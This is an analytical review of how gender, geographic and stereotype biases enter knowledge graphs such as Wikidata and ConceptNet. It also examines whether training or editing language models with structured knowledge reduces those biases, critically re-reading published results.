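Outside knowledge can correct a stereotype only if its source does not contain the same stereotype. Developers commonly take such knowledge from Wikipedia or from Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers and automated programs have built since 2012 to store facts for Wikipedia and its sister projects. Bias can enter when someone decides whether a person deserves an entry, when an editor or a program fits a fact about that person into the graph's categories, and when developers convert the graph into vectors, as they often do.

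### Who edits

Kraft and Soulier cite a 2023 report in which women made up 13 per cent of active editors on Wikipedia and its sister projects, and gender-diverse people 4 per cent. The figures for 2024 were similar, at 14 and 5 per cent. In the 2023 report, 82 per cent of editors had a qualification beyond secondary school. Other editors are more likely to undo women's contributions, especially when the women are new, and some women and LGBTQ editors have received death threats. Automation does not even out coverage, since more bots add material about Germany than about Vietnam.

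It is harder to show that the mix of editors causes the gaps in content. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies of Wikidata, separates gaps that editors create from gaps that come from the world or from published sources. If a country has elected few women to the European Parliament, a correct graph will contain few of them. But Western artists have about four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and their works have nine times as many. The number and importance of the artists do not explain these differences. For gender, the evidence points more to causes outside Wikidata. Zhang and Terveen (2021) report in *Quantifying the Gap* that fewer than 22 per cent of Wikidata's entries on people were about women, but that entries on women and men were of similar quality, so the difference was mainly in who had an entry.

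### Who counts as notable

Wikipedia accepts biographies only of people whom its editors consider notable, usually because independent publications have written about them. *Wikipedia's gender gap is reversing* (ThePrint, 2026) gives the example of the physicist Donna Strickland, who had no Wikipedia page until she won a Nobel Prize. Fortune (2021) reported Francesca Tripodi's finding that editors were more likely to nominate pages about women for deletion than pages about men. Earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics, summarised by PsyPost, found that male academics were about twice as likely as female academics to have a biography.

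The barrier to women having Wikipedia biographies can change. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study of 5,825 biology professors at American research universities. Women were less likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but 25 per cent more likely in 2024. Members of Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes missing biographies of women, created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015. The women with biographies had fewer publications and shorter careers than the men who had them, so the standard for inclusion in this field may now be lower for women. A survey of 1,839 professors in Germany found a similar advantage for women in science and engineering.

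Most of the biographies in the American study must still be about men. Men held 64 per cent of the posts, so even with a 25 per cent higher chance of having a biography, women would have only about 41 per cent of the total. Editors were no longer contributing to the gap, which came from men holding more of the posts.

### How large the gaps are

*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) provides the most recent count of people in Wikidata. *Celebrating a Milestone* (Smith) gives figures for the English Wikipedia for December 2024, and Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red gives them for June 2026.

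| | Date | People | Women, share of all | Women, share of those with a stated gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata (Kraft and Soulier) | October 2022 | 10.2 million | 19.5% | 24.5% |
| Wikidata (Kronk) | August 2026 | 6.5 million | 23.0% | 28.7% |
| English Wikipedia | December 2024 | 2.04 million | 20.0% | – |
| English Wikipedia | June 2026 | 2.14 million | 20.4% | – |

The two Wikidata rows do not establish a trend. Kronk's dataset has about half a million fewer women than Wikidata already had in 2022, so it evidently covers only part of Wikidata, and that part may differ from the rest.

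In the Wikipedia rows, which are easier to compare, women's share of biographies was 15.5 per cent about ten years before the 2024 count. Between the last two dates, the encyclopedia gained about 95,000 biographies, of which about 27,000, or 28 per cent, were of women. Women's overall share rose by less than half a percentage point because the new biographies joined two million older ones. Older reference works may be even less balanced. Martel and Villeneuve (2026), in *Cartographier le fossé des genres dans les ressources biographiques*, compared 101 biographical reference works, and women's share across them appears to be about 11 per cent.

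The geographic gaps are larger than the gender gap. Western Europe and North America account for about 53 per cent of the citizenship statements that Kronk counted, but 14 per cent of the world's population. Only 38 per cent of people in the data had a citizenship statement. Kronk also reports that just 2.5 per cent of birthplaces were rural, compared with 27.4 per cent of the world's population. The 2.5 per cent figure is very uncertain because Kronk could not classify the birthplaces of another 508,000 people, and villages may be the most likely places to lack map coordinates. The true share could be anywhere from 2 to 24 per cent, depending on how many of these birthplaces were rural.

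### Which categories the schema allows

A graph's schema determines what editors can record. Wikidata has one property for "sex or gender", whose values include female, male, intersex, non-binary and transgender female. According to *Assessing knowledge organization systems from a gender perspective*, this is a wider range than Wikipedia's categories offer, but editors dispute whether one property should cover both sex and gender. Because Wikidata gives trans women a separate value, a program that retrieves everyone labelled "female" leaves them out.

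Other choices are more openly political. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of bias in knowledge graphs (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), gives the examples of how many spouses a person may have and whether to classify someone as a "terrorist" or a "protester". A missing category can also hide a problem. In one medical case, gaps in the terminology led to under-reporting of race-related incidents.

### What automatic extraction adds

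Programs that extract triples from text make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Kraft and Usbeck describe tests in which a widely used name-recognition program made more errors with female names, and several programs did worse with non-white names. Another program identified spouses more reliably for men than for women, although its data had more examples of women with spouses. Even when a woman has an article, the triples extracted from it can therefore be fewer or less accurate.

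Extraction can also turn an opinion into an apparent fact. Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) did this on purpose in *StereoKG*, a graph of stereotypes and cultural knowledge intended to help models detect hate speech. They searched Reddit and Twitter for phrases such as "Why are … so" combined with the name of a religious or national group, and collected 11,259 questions and statements. One program rewrote the questions as statements, and another split the statements into triples. "Why are the French so elitist?" would become a triple linking the French to "elitist", with no sign that it began as a question. The graph had 4,722 entries, and a classifier rated 49 per cent of those about the French as negative, compared with 21 per cent for Germans. The search phrases attract complaints, so these shares do not measure general opinion. A developer who collected common-sense knowledge from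 the same websites could acquire the same triples unintentionally.

### Stereotypes recorded as common sense

ConceptNet is a graph of everyday knowledge that grew out of a project asking web users for common-sense statements. GenericsKB is a collection of general sentences from websites. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou et al., 2021) found the triples (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing) in ConceptNet, as well as an obscene one about women. GenericsKB included a description of lawyers as a "registered menace to society".

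To count such statements, the researchers chose 329 words for nationalities, religions, genders and professions. They collected more than 100,000 ConceptNet triples and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences containing these words, and rewrote the triples as sentences. They then hid the group's name, so that the classifiers' own prejudices would not affect the result, and had two classifiers label each sentence positive, negative or neutral. One measured sentiment, or emotional tone, and the other measured regard, the attitude that a sentence expresses towards the group. For each group,

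negative share = 100 × negative statements / all statements about the group,

and the positive share works the same way. Mehrabi and colleagues count both as harmful overgeneralisation, since "British people are brilliant" also attributes a trait to everyone in a group.

| | Positive or negative by sentiment | Positive or negative by regard |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| GenericsKB | 36.5% | 38.6% |

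These figures do not measure the share of stereotyped or derogatory statements, because they include praise and the classifiers were often wrong. When human raters checked a sample from ConceptNet, they found prejudice in only 34 per cent of the statements that the regard classifier had marked negative. The sentiment classifier was right in 53 per cent of cases, but it missed about three-quarters of the statements that the raters considered prejudiced. The raters agreed only moderately with one another.

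The difference between the two sources is large enough to remain despite such errors, though some of it may come from style. Many ConceptNet triples are bare definitions, such as "an American is a citizen of America", while GenericsKB has full sentences with more room for judgement. Even a low rate of polarised triples can matter when a system retrieves several at once. If 4.5 per cent of the ConceptNet triples about a group were polarised, a system that retrieved 20 of them at random would have a 60 per cent chance of retrieving at least one polarised triple.

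Khan, Breslin and Curry (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Multimodal Scene Graph Generation*, describe systems that use knowledge graphs to turn a picture into a list of objects and relationships. They warn that a graph linking "nurse" mostly to "female" could make a system label women as nurses too often. The example is hypothetical and comes with no measurement of how often this happens.

### How to measure bias in a graph embedding

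Neural networks work with numbers, so developers often convert a graph into an embedding, which gives every person, relation and object a vector. In a simple method called TransE, the vector for a person plus the vector for "has profession" should match the vector for that person's profession. The model scores a possible triple as

score = (person + relation) · object,

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

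WEAT's cosine comparison does not suit knowledge graph embeddings, because the model never compares a person directly with a profession. In *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) first tried comparing the model's scores for Barack and Michelle Obama, but the result depended too much on the two individuals. The comparison ranked "military commander" as one of the most female professions, although Wikidata listed 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones.

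They then changed one person's vector slightly, moving it in the direction that raises the score for "male" and lowers the score for "female", and checked which professions became more likely. With TransE, the change in a profession's score is

α × (male − female) · profession,

where α is the size of the step. Suppose α is 0.01, male − female is (2, −1), "doctor" is (3, 1) and "nurse" is (−1, 2). The score for "doctor" then rises by 0.01 × (6 − 1) = 0.05, and the score for "nurse" falls by 0.04. Nothing about the person has changed except gender, so the embedding must associate doctors with men and nurses with women. The person's own vector cancels out here, but in more complex models it does not, and the researchers average the change over everyone in the graph.

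| Profession in Wikidata | Men | Women | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | 6,664 | 280 | 0.121 towards men |
| Priest | 21,781 | 270 | 0.089 towards men |
| Homekeeper | 1 | 322 | 0.120 towards women |
| Nurse | 212 | 1,896 | 0.108 towards women |

The scores mostly follow the counts, but "banker" has a stronger male score than "priest", even though women are 4 per cent of the bankers and only 1 per cent of the priests. Fisher and colleagues could not identify the cause, since every vector also depends on the entries connected to it. Counting people in a graph is therefore not enough to predict the bias of its embedding. A fact-checking program that used such vectors could be slower to accept a true statement that a woman is a politician.

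### Three faults and their repairs

A knowledge source can be biased because it leaves people out, because it contains false or demeaning statements, or because its editors selected true statements unevenly. These problems need different repairs.

Correcting for missing people means writing new entries and linking them to existing ones. Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* reports that articles about women from organised editing events had fewer infoboxes, the fact panels beside an article, and that readers were less likely to reach them through links. DBpedia, another large graph, takes its facts from infoboxes, so a new Wikipedia article without one may add very little about the woman to the graph. More entries also do not guarantee a fairer embedding. In one experiment that Kraft and Usbeck review, researchers added women to the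 five most common occupations until the numbers of women and men were equal. The model then predicted more women, but its predictions were further from the proportions in the data than before.

False or demeaning statements should be corrected or deleted, which is easy for the triple about dishonest lawyers but harder at scale. Mehrabi and colleagues removed every ConceptNet triple that either classifier had marked positive or negative, then retrained COMeT, a model that generates new triples. Human raters judged 60.5 per cent of its output neutral, up from 55.8 per cent, but the share they considered valid fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent. The filter could not distinguish prejudice from accurate statements about good or bad things.

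Neither repair works when the statements are true but unevenly selected. Only 0.23 per cent of the people in Kronk's dataset have a recorded sexual orientation, and three-quarters of those are not heterosexual, probably because editors rarely think heterosexuality worth recording. Even if every statement were correct, a model that learned from them would greatly overestimate how many people are gay. Deleting the statements would remove information about gay people's lives from the record, and recording everyone's orientation would invade privacy. It would be better for developers not to treat the recorded cases as a representative sample of the population.

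A complete and accurate record can still lead a model to a biased conclusion. Kraft and Usbeck point out that a knowledge graph listing only male American presidents is accurate, but that a model could wrongly infer from it that a woman cannot become president. Inventing a female president would make the graph false, so the developer has to correct the model's inference instead.

### Whose view the data records

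Kraft and Soulier object to the label "knowledge". They argue that AI engineers tend to treat knowledge as independent of whoever holds it, and so expect bias only in statistical models. They cite, for example, Google researchers who described knowledge graphs as factual by nature. Kraft and Soulier draw instead on feminist philosophers who hold that knowledge is situated, meaning that a person's place in society affects what they notice, what they consider worth recording and whom they believe.

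Most of what people know comes from others, so it matters whom they believe. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice makes people believe a speaker less than they should. A related injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts to describe a group's experience, as when women had no term for sexual harassment. Kraft and Soulier see the hostility towards women who edit Wikipedia as an example of the first, and gaps in Wikipedia and Wikidata as an example of the second. If a developer adds material from these sources to a model and calls it knowledge, the views of a mostly male, Western and educated group appear neutral, and users have less reason to question them.

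Kraft and Soulier's argument is strongest for selection and classification. Who enters the data may well affect whether a poet from Vietnam has an entry, though it does not change where Dante was born. The argument explains the gender gap less convincingly, since the reference works that Martel and Villeneuve examined seem to include an even smaller share of women. Kraft and Soulier could answer that older reference works also had narrow groups of authors. Their evidence about engineers is also thin. It relies on a 1993 study, a 2000 analysis and a few recent statements, and they acknowledge that newer research is needed.

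### Can people correct a graph fact by fact?

The main reply is that a graph is much easier to examine and repair than a model's weights. Anyone can read a triple, check its source and change the triple, whereas a model's association between secretaries and women is not stored in any single weight. Wikidata can also hold conflicting statements, each with its own reference, so it does not have to present one view as the only one.

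The evidence supports much of this. Kronk's program analysed data on 6.5 million people in about eight minutes on an ordinary computer, whereas the audit of LAION-400M had to train classifiers to guess the gender of the people in the dataset's pictures. Women in Red shows that volunteers can close a gap once they identify it, and the count of women biologists shows that outsiders can verify the result.

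But reading a graph one fact at a time does not reveal what is missing. The biology study had to compile a list of professors from university departments before it could tell who lacked a biography. Citing a source for each statement does not help with uneven selection either, because every statement that was included may be well sourced. The right to edit also helps people less when other editors resist their changes. Kraft and Soulier describe Equalpedia, a German project that raised public money to write about women and LGBTQ people on Wikipedia. Other editors fought its changes, and its founders eventually built a separate website.

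Corrections also do not reach copies that developers have already made. KELM, a text collection that Google researchers generated from Wikidata, covers 1.8 million people, of whom 19 per cent are women. In Wikidata itself, women made up 24.5 per cent of people with a stated gender in 2022, though part of the difference may come from KELM's earlier date. Models trained on such copies, or on Wikidata itself, as KEPLER and CoLAKE were, keep the old version until someone retrains them.

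## Training models on structured knowledge

Nearly all research on how training on a knowledge graph affects social bias uses text-only models. Most of these models were released between 2018 and 2023 and are much smaller than current ones.

### Teaching a model that a CEO is an employee

Ma, Zhao and Okumura (2024), in *Debiasing Large Language Models with Structured Knowledge*, report some of the largest reductions in bias from this kind of training. They start from the idea that a word takes on the tone of the texts in which it appears. A classifier gave GPT-2's text about CEOs an average score of 44 out of 100 for positive regard, compared with 1 for its text about labourers. "Employee" is a broader word that covers both CEOs and janitors, so linking "CEO" more closely to "employee" should weaken the link between "CEO" and praise.

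The method has four steps:

1. Collect nouns for people from WordNet, a large database of English words. Ma and colleagues replaced names with definitions ("William Shakespeare" became "dramatist") and shortened compounds to their last word, which left 6,904 nouns.
2. Find ConceptNet triples that connect these nouns to broader or narrower terms by the relation "is a", such as (janitor, IsA, employee).
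3. Turn each triple into a sentence, such as "a CEO is an employee". This produced 33,224 sentences.
4. Give the model a second round of pre-training on the sentences, with the same objective as in the first. GPT-Neo, an open model similar to GPT-2, predicts the next word, while BERT and RoBERTa fill in hidden words.

Using only one relation also keeps out triples such as the one that links lawyers to dishonesty, which has the relation "RelatedTo".

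Ma and colleagues measured bias mainly by how far a model's CrowS-Pairs score was from the ideal of 50. The average distance fell from 12.6 to 6.6 for GPT-Neo and from 16.8 to 6.5 for RoBERTa. They also report an improvement for Meta's LLaMA2, but its scores are nearly identical to those in the same table for GPT-2 after training on Wikipedia text. One of the two rows is probably a mistake, so neither is reliable.

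### When a lower score hides a reversal

RoBERTa's scores got worse in some categories, with the distance from 50 rising from 6.0 to 17.3 for nationality and from 24.3 to 31.9 for religion. These biases also changed direction, as the original scores in Ma and colleagues' appendix show.

| RoBERTa on CrowS-Pairs | Score before | Score after | Distance from 50 before | Distance from 50 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
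| Race | 69.3 | 54.1 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| Gender | 59.5 | 48.1 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Socioeconomic status | 72.1 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| Nationality | 56.0 | 32.7 | 6.0 | 17.3 |
| Religion | 74.3 | 18.1 | 24.3 | 31.9 |

Before the extra training, RoBERTa scored the stereotyped sentence higher in about 78 of the 105 pairs on religion, compared with about 19 afterwards. Its overall average fell from 66.8 to 43.5, but the reported distance of 6.5 from 50 combines categories above and below 50, which partly cancel out. If each category's distance is calculated first and then averaged, RoBERTa's bias falls from 17.6 to 10.6, a smaller reduction than in the headline figures.

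The evidence is clearer for GPT-Neo, whose average score fell from 62.6 to 56.6 with no category moving far below 50. Bias increased only in the sexual orientation category, where the score rose from 69.0 to 72.6. For BERT, however, the disability score rose from 58.3 to 75.0, a stronger bias in the original direction, although the category has only 60 pairs.

Ma and colleagues attribute the weaker results in some categories to a lack of relevant sentences. They estimate that 49 per cent of the training sentences concern gender and only 0.3 per cent sexual orientation. This explanation fits the results for GPT-Neo but not those for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's distance for sexual orientation fell from 17.9 to 5.9, while its distance for socioeconomic status hardly improved, although 14 per cent of the sentences concern that category. The percentages are rough because they come from a classifier that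 had to assign every sentence to one of the nine categories, even a sentence such as "a janitor is an employee".

### How much of the gain comes from structure?

Any further training can change a bias score, so Ma and colleagues also trained the same models on three other sets of sentences. The first came from Wikipedia. LLaMA2 wrote the second, with a sentence about each noun and its broader term. The third paired synonyms from ConceptNet in the form "X is similar to Y". The table gives average CrowS-Pairs scores.

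| Extra training | GPT-Neo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 60.5 | 66.8 |
| Wikipedia text | 60.6 | 43.0 | 65.2 |
| Sentences by LLaMA2 | 60.5 | 58.0 | 64.5 |
| Synonyms | 59.3 | 56.6 | 62.6 |
| "Is a" sentences | 56.6 | 56.3 | 43.5 |

For GPT-Neo, ordinary Wikipedia text produced a third of the improvement and synonyms just over half. The "is a" sentences did better than either, but Ma and colleagues do not mark the advantage over synonyms as statistically significant for this model. For BERT, synonyms worked almost as well as "is a" sentences. The hierarchy of broader and narrower terms therefore seems to matter less than the explanation about CEOs and employees implies.

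BERT's score on religion dropped from 76.2 to 24.8 after training on Wikipedia articles not chosen for their treatment of religion, which is a reason to be cautious about the measure itself. RoBERTa's reversals after the "is a" training may also be a side effect of further training, since it is hard to see how "a janitor is an employee" would teach a model the opposite of a religious stereotype.

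LLaMA2's sentences covered the same pairs of words as the "is a" sentences but brought only a third of the gain for GPT-Neo. Ma and colleagues suggest that LLaMA2's sentences contained errors and bias, such as a description of the CEO as the "highest-level leader". The difference may also be due to style. The "is a" sentences are short and uniform, with no pronouns or praise, and a model that reads 33,224 of them may simply become less likely to make colourful statements about people. Two further controls would help separate the effect of knowledge from that of style: sentences with deliberately wrong categories, such as "a CEO is a toddler", and correct sentences about things other than people, such as "an oak is a tree". If either brought as large a gain as the original "is a" sentences, knowledge about people would not be the cause.

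The scoring method may also account for part of the change. For GPT-Neo, Ma and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, including the words that name the groups, which the original CrowS-Pairs method leaves out of the score. Training on thousands of nouns for people changes the probabilities of such words.

### Other tests of the same models

Results on StereoSet partly confirm the improvement. The share of cases where the model preferred the stereotype fell from 64.4 to 60.6 per cent for GPT-Neo and from 63.1 to 57.2 per cent for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's religious bias rose slightly on this test, from 53.2 to 57.0, instead of reversing. Gender bias, the subject of nearly half the training sentences, fell from 69.8 to 58.7 in RoBERTa but hardly changed in GPT-Neo. In BERT it rose from 65.9 to 71.8, although it had fallen on CrowS-Pairs.

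The models also wrote more neutral text. When GPT-Neo continued sentences from Wikipedia about men and women, its average score for neutral regard rose from 24 to 61 out of 100. But this measure combines all the text about a category instead of comparing groups, so a model's score could rise even if it wrote neutrally about men and still insulted women.

The training lowered GPT-2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two possible answers, from 70.3 to 57.3 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-Neo lost about 5 points. Ma and colleagues find no significant difference across eight tasks, but for these models six of the eight involved further training on the task itself, which could restore some of the lost accuracy before the test.

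### Adding facts about individuals

KEPLER and CoLAKE, the two modified versions of RoBERTa that Kraft and Soulier tested, learned facts about particular people, places and things from the knowledge graph Wikidata, rather than general statements about types of people. KEPLER converts both the graph's entries and texts about them into vectors, and trains on the graph and the text together. CoLAKE attaches to each text the part of the graph about the things the text mentions, then learns to fill in hidden words and entries.

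The average CrowS-Pairs scores of all three models are between 58 and 59, so the added facts made almost no difference overall. Kraft and Soulier describe their results as inconsistent and conclude that adding knowledge does not solve bias. But their separate scores for gender and race have a pattern that is not visible in the averages.

| Measure | Ideal | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
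| Gender, SEAT | 0 | 0.940 | 0.789 | 0.329 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 60.15 | 59.39 | 54.41 |
| Gender, StereoSet (ICAT) | 100 | 60.48 | 68.63 | 70.43 |
| Race, SEAT | 0 | 0.307 | 0.374 | 0.340 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 63.57 | 64.92 | 64.53 |
| Race, StereoSet (ICAT) | 100 | 68.93 | 63.96 | 65.09 |

Both modified models score better than RoBERTa on gender and worse on race, on all three measures. Bias may have shifted from one category to the other, but some of the differences are tiny. The changes for race on CrowS-Pairs come from just five to seven of 516 pairs. The ICAT scores could also have changed because the models became better or worse at modelling language. Comparing the models with a version of RoBERTa that had received the same amount of extra training without the graph would help show whether the graph shifted the bias.

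Kraft and Soulier also checked whether the models were as accurate on facts about women as on facts about men. They turned Wikidata triples about people into sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and counted how often a model's top prediction was correct.

| | Facts about women | Facts about men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 12.7% | 19.4% | 6.7 points |
| KEPLER | 13.1% | 18.8% | 5.7 points |
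| CoLAKE | 13.8% | 21.0% | 7.3 points |

CoLAKE became more accurate on both groups but improved more on men, so the gap widened slightly. KEPLER's gap narrowed, partly because its accuracy on men fell. Gender may not explain the whole gap, since the men in Wikidata may be more famous on average or have occupations that are easier to guess. Still, these models give wrong answers about women more often than about men, and the added facts did little to change that.

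The models may not have absorbed enough knowledge for a strong test of its effect on bias. On the full set of Wikidata facts, accuracy rose only from 22.0 per cent for RoBERTa to 23.8 for KEPLER and 24.2 for CoLAKE. Kraft and Soulier regard this as sufficient proof that the enhancement worked, but a gain of about two points does not show how a larger gain would affect bias.

The difference from Ma and colleagues' results is less surprising given what each graph contained. One included facts such as Dante's birthplace, which have no bearing on whether secretaries are women, while the other included facts such as "a secretary is a worker", which at least concern the word "secretary". If the improvement in GPT-Neo does come from knowledge, what that knowledge is about probably matters more than whether it is structured.

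### More common sense, more bias

Common-sense graphs contain general statements about groups, so they can affect stereotypes more directly. In *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?*, Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) trained three language models on ConceptNet and on a common-sense subset of Wikidata. The models learned to complete triples, for example by supplying what a gentleman "is capable of". The researchers then used sentiment and regard classifiers to find groups that the completions described favorably or unfavorably.

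According to Kraft and Soulier's account of the results, bias increased with the size of the graph. The smallest model, trained on ConceptNet, gave unusually negative descriptions of Colombians, Afghans and Indians, and unusually positive ones of teachers and doctors. Melotte and colleagues also found that larger language models had more nuanced biases but were more biased in certain categories. They attribute this to the greater knowledge these models acquired in pre-training.

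These models generate new entries for a graph, so they probably imitate their source more closely than a general assistant would. However, Mehrabi and colleagues found the same overgeneralisations in another model trained on ConceptNet, which writes stories. Size may not be the cause in Melotte and colleagues' experiment, because the two graphs follow different principles and so also differ in content. For example, a large graph of "is a" statements could well be less harmful than a small graph of opinions.

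### Editing a stereotype as if it were a fact

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained model, such as who leads a country, while leaving other facts unchanged. *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing*, by Ruizhe Chen and colleagues, adapts this idea to bias with a method called Fairness Stamp (FAST). The paper also introduces a benchmark, BiasKE, which their later papers call BiaScope.

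FAST responds to a criticism of methods that make a model treat groups as interchangeable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, argue that earlier methods cause factual errors because they equalise groups without checking whether a difference is real. Most people would want a model to be equally willing to complete "skilled at engineering" with a man or a woman, but a model that treated "mom" and "dad" as equally likely in "My [mom/dad] gives birth to me" would get a basic fact wrong. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BioPro*, extend this objection to vision-language models.

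FAST represents a stereotype as a triple, such as (Mom, is more likely to, take care of the child), and first finds the layer of the model that contributes most to it. Suppose the model gives "take care of the child" a probability of 0.7 after "Mom is more likely to" and 0.3 after "Dad is more likely to". The difference, 0.4, is the total effect of changing the subject. FAST then runs the "Dad" prompt again but restores one layer's internal values from the "Mom" run. If the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, that layer has an indirect effect of 0.3. FAST repeats this for every layer and selects the one with the largest indirect effect. In BERT, this was the last layer.

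Next, FAST adds a small network to the selected layer and trains only this addition, leaving all the original weights fixed. Training minimises

L = L_e + α L_s1 + β L_s2.

The first term, L_e, is the average gap between the probabilities for a stereotype and for its counterpart, here |0.7 − 0.3| = 0.4. The other two terms penalise unwanted changes by comparing the model's full range of predictions before and after editing, L_s1 for the same prompts and L_s2 for neutral prompts such as "Mom is". The numbers α and β set how much these penalties count.

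To measure how well edited models retain true facts, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write common-sense statements about the groups and checked them by hand. The retention score is the percentage of these statements for which the edited model makes the same prediction as the original. The results below are for gender in BERT. AutoDebias and MABEL are earlier debiasing methods, and MEMIT is a general method for editing facts that the researchers adapted for debiasing.

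| Method | Stereotype preferred on StereoSet (ideal 50) | Retention score |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 60.3 | 100 |
| AutoDebias | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| MABEL | 56.3 | 66.7 |
| MEMIT | 59.6 | 93.8 |
| FAST, first term only | 47.9 | 52.4 |
| FAST, all three terms | 51.2 | 95.8 |

The two FAST rows are the best evidence for the criticism, because they differ only in the penalties. When the researchers trained the model only to close the gaps, it changed its prediction on almost half of the facts and became much worse at ordinary language. The penalties prevented most of this damage. *Editable Fairness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that FAST was less successful with larger models. In Llama-2, it lowered the StereoSet score from 66.3 to 55.7, but the model changed its prediction on 21 per cent of the facts.

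These figures warrant some caution. Most of the BERT retention scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that the test used only 48 facts and that one changed prediction lowers the score by about two points. The score also measures agreement with the original model, not factual accuracy, so an edit that corrected a mistake would lower it. Chen and colleagues collected their stereotypes from six datasets, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. If FAST was trained on statements that also appear in the tests, its near-perfect bias scores are weak evidence of how it handles stereotypes it has not encountered. It did almost as well on reworded versions, but those express the same stereotypes.

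FAST still aims for equal probabilities, but only for statements that someone has listed as stereotypes, so the hard decision is which statements to list. Childbirth is an easy case. "Most nurses are women" is harder because it is true in many countries and also the source of a stereotype, and neither the triples nor the loss can determine whether a model should keep it.

Reducing a stereotype is also technically harder than changing an ordinary fact. According to *BiasEdit* (2025), editing a fact requires only raising or lowering one probability, while debiasing requires lowering the stereotype's probability and raising that of its opposite at the same time.

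### When correcting one person changes another

Edits unrelated to stereotypes can still affect groups unevenly. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) made 3,516 edits to facts about people, such as their citizenship, native language or gender, in five language models. For example, they changed the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English, then asked about Barack Obama's native language. An ideal edit would not change the model's confidence in the correct answer, English.

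Halevy and colleagues measured how much an edit changed the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative. If the probabilities for Obama were 0.7 for English and 0.1 for Dutch before the edit, and 0.5 and 0.2 after it, the preference would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, a change of −0.3. They then averaged these changes by race, region and gender.

Researchers concluded that the edited models became less confident about Asian and African people in particular. When they used an editing method called MEND to change a random person's citizenship to an African or Asian country, the model became less confident about Black and East Asian citizens of those continents. The effect was weaker for citizens of North American countries, perhaps because the training data had given the model firmer knowledge of them. Editing a person's gender could also change the model's prediction of their field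 of work.

Simple retraining on the new facts did the most harm to knowledge about people from North America and Europe, and in three of the models, confidence fell more for facts about men than for facts about women. The results therefore do not show that editing always disadvantages the same groups. Still, a developer who corrects facts about one group should test the model's knowledge of others, using a retention test with more than the 48 statements used here.

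### A weak case for graph-augmented training

*Detecting and Mitigating Bias in LLMs through Knowledge Graph-Augmented Training* (Kumar, Kumar and Shalini, 2025) makes the most direct claim that knowledge graphs reduce bias. It reports that demographic parity rose by 15 per cent and accuracy by 5 per cent on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies used to study gender stereotypes. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, it reports a 10 per cent improvement in equal opportunity and a 7 per cent reduction in racial bias.

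The paper does not provide enough information to support these claims. It never names the knowledge graph, so nobody can examine it or repeat the experiment. The abstract lists Gender Shades, Bias in Bios and FairFace as the datasets, but the methods section lists Bias in Bios, CelebA and COMPAS, and the paper gives no bias result for CelebA. It also describes joining the graph's vectors to GPT-4's internal vectors during training, but does not explain how the researchers had access to the internals of a closed model.

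Even if the figures are correct, they cannot be credited to the graph, because Kumar and colleagues also used two established ways of reducing bias without one. They added examples with people's gender or race changed, and they used adversarial training, in which a second network tries to detect a person's group from the model's output and the model learns to prevent this. The paper does not test these two methods without the graph. The written results also give only percentages, so it is unclear whether a 15 per cent rise in parity means 15 percentage points or a relative increase, such as from 0.40 to 0.46.

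### Has anyone tested a graph-trained vision-language model?

Developers have also trained vision-language models on knowledge graphs. *Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training with Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes Knowledge-CLIP, a version of OpenAI's CLIP trained further on three graphs. VisualSem links pictures and descriptions of about 90,000 concepts. Visual Genome records how objects in a picture relate to each other, and ConceptNet supplies relations between words.

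The subject and object of each triple can be images or text, while the relation is always text. Knowledge-CLIP converts all three into vectors and combines them in an additional network. During training, the model learns to fill in a hidden part of a triple, either by choosing the missing subject or object from others in the batch or by predicting the missing relation. Training also uses an entry's neighbours in the graph. A final loss term keeps the model's output close to the original CLIP's so that the model retains what CLIP had learned.

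The graphs improved ordinary performance, raising accuracy on a standard set of questions about images from 74.1 to 76.1 per cent. In a smaller version, the full method raised accuracy from 68.9 to 72.5 per cent, whereas training CLIP for longer on the new data raised it to 69.1. For this task, then, the way the model used the graph mattered more than the additional data.

Pan and colleagues did not test Knowledge-CLIP for social bias, and there appears to be no published bias test of any vision-language model trained on a knowledge graph. Bias studies usually examine widely used models. For example, *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) covers 22 popular open assistants, including LLaVA and InternVL. The effect of knowledge graphs on bias has long been an open question for text models too. *Great Truths are Always Simple* (2022) adds common-sense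 graphs to language models but leaves the question of how far the combination can reduce bias to future work.

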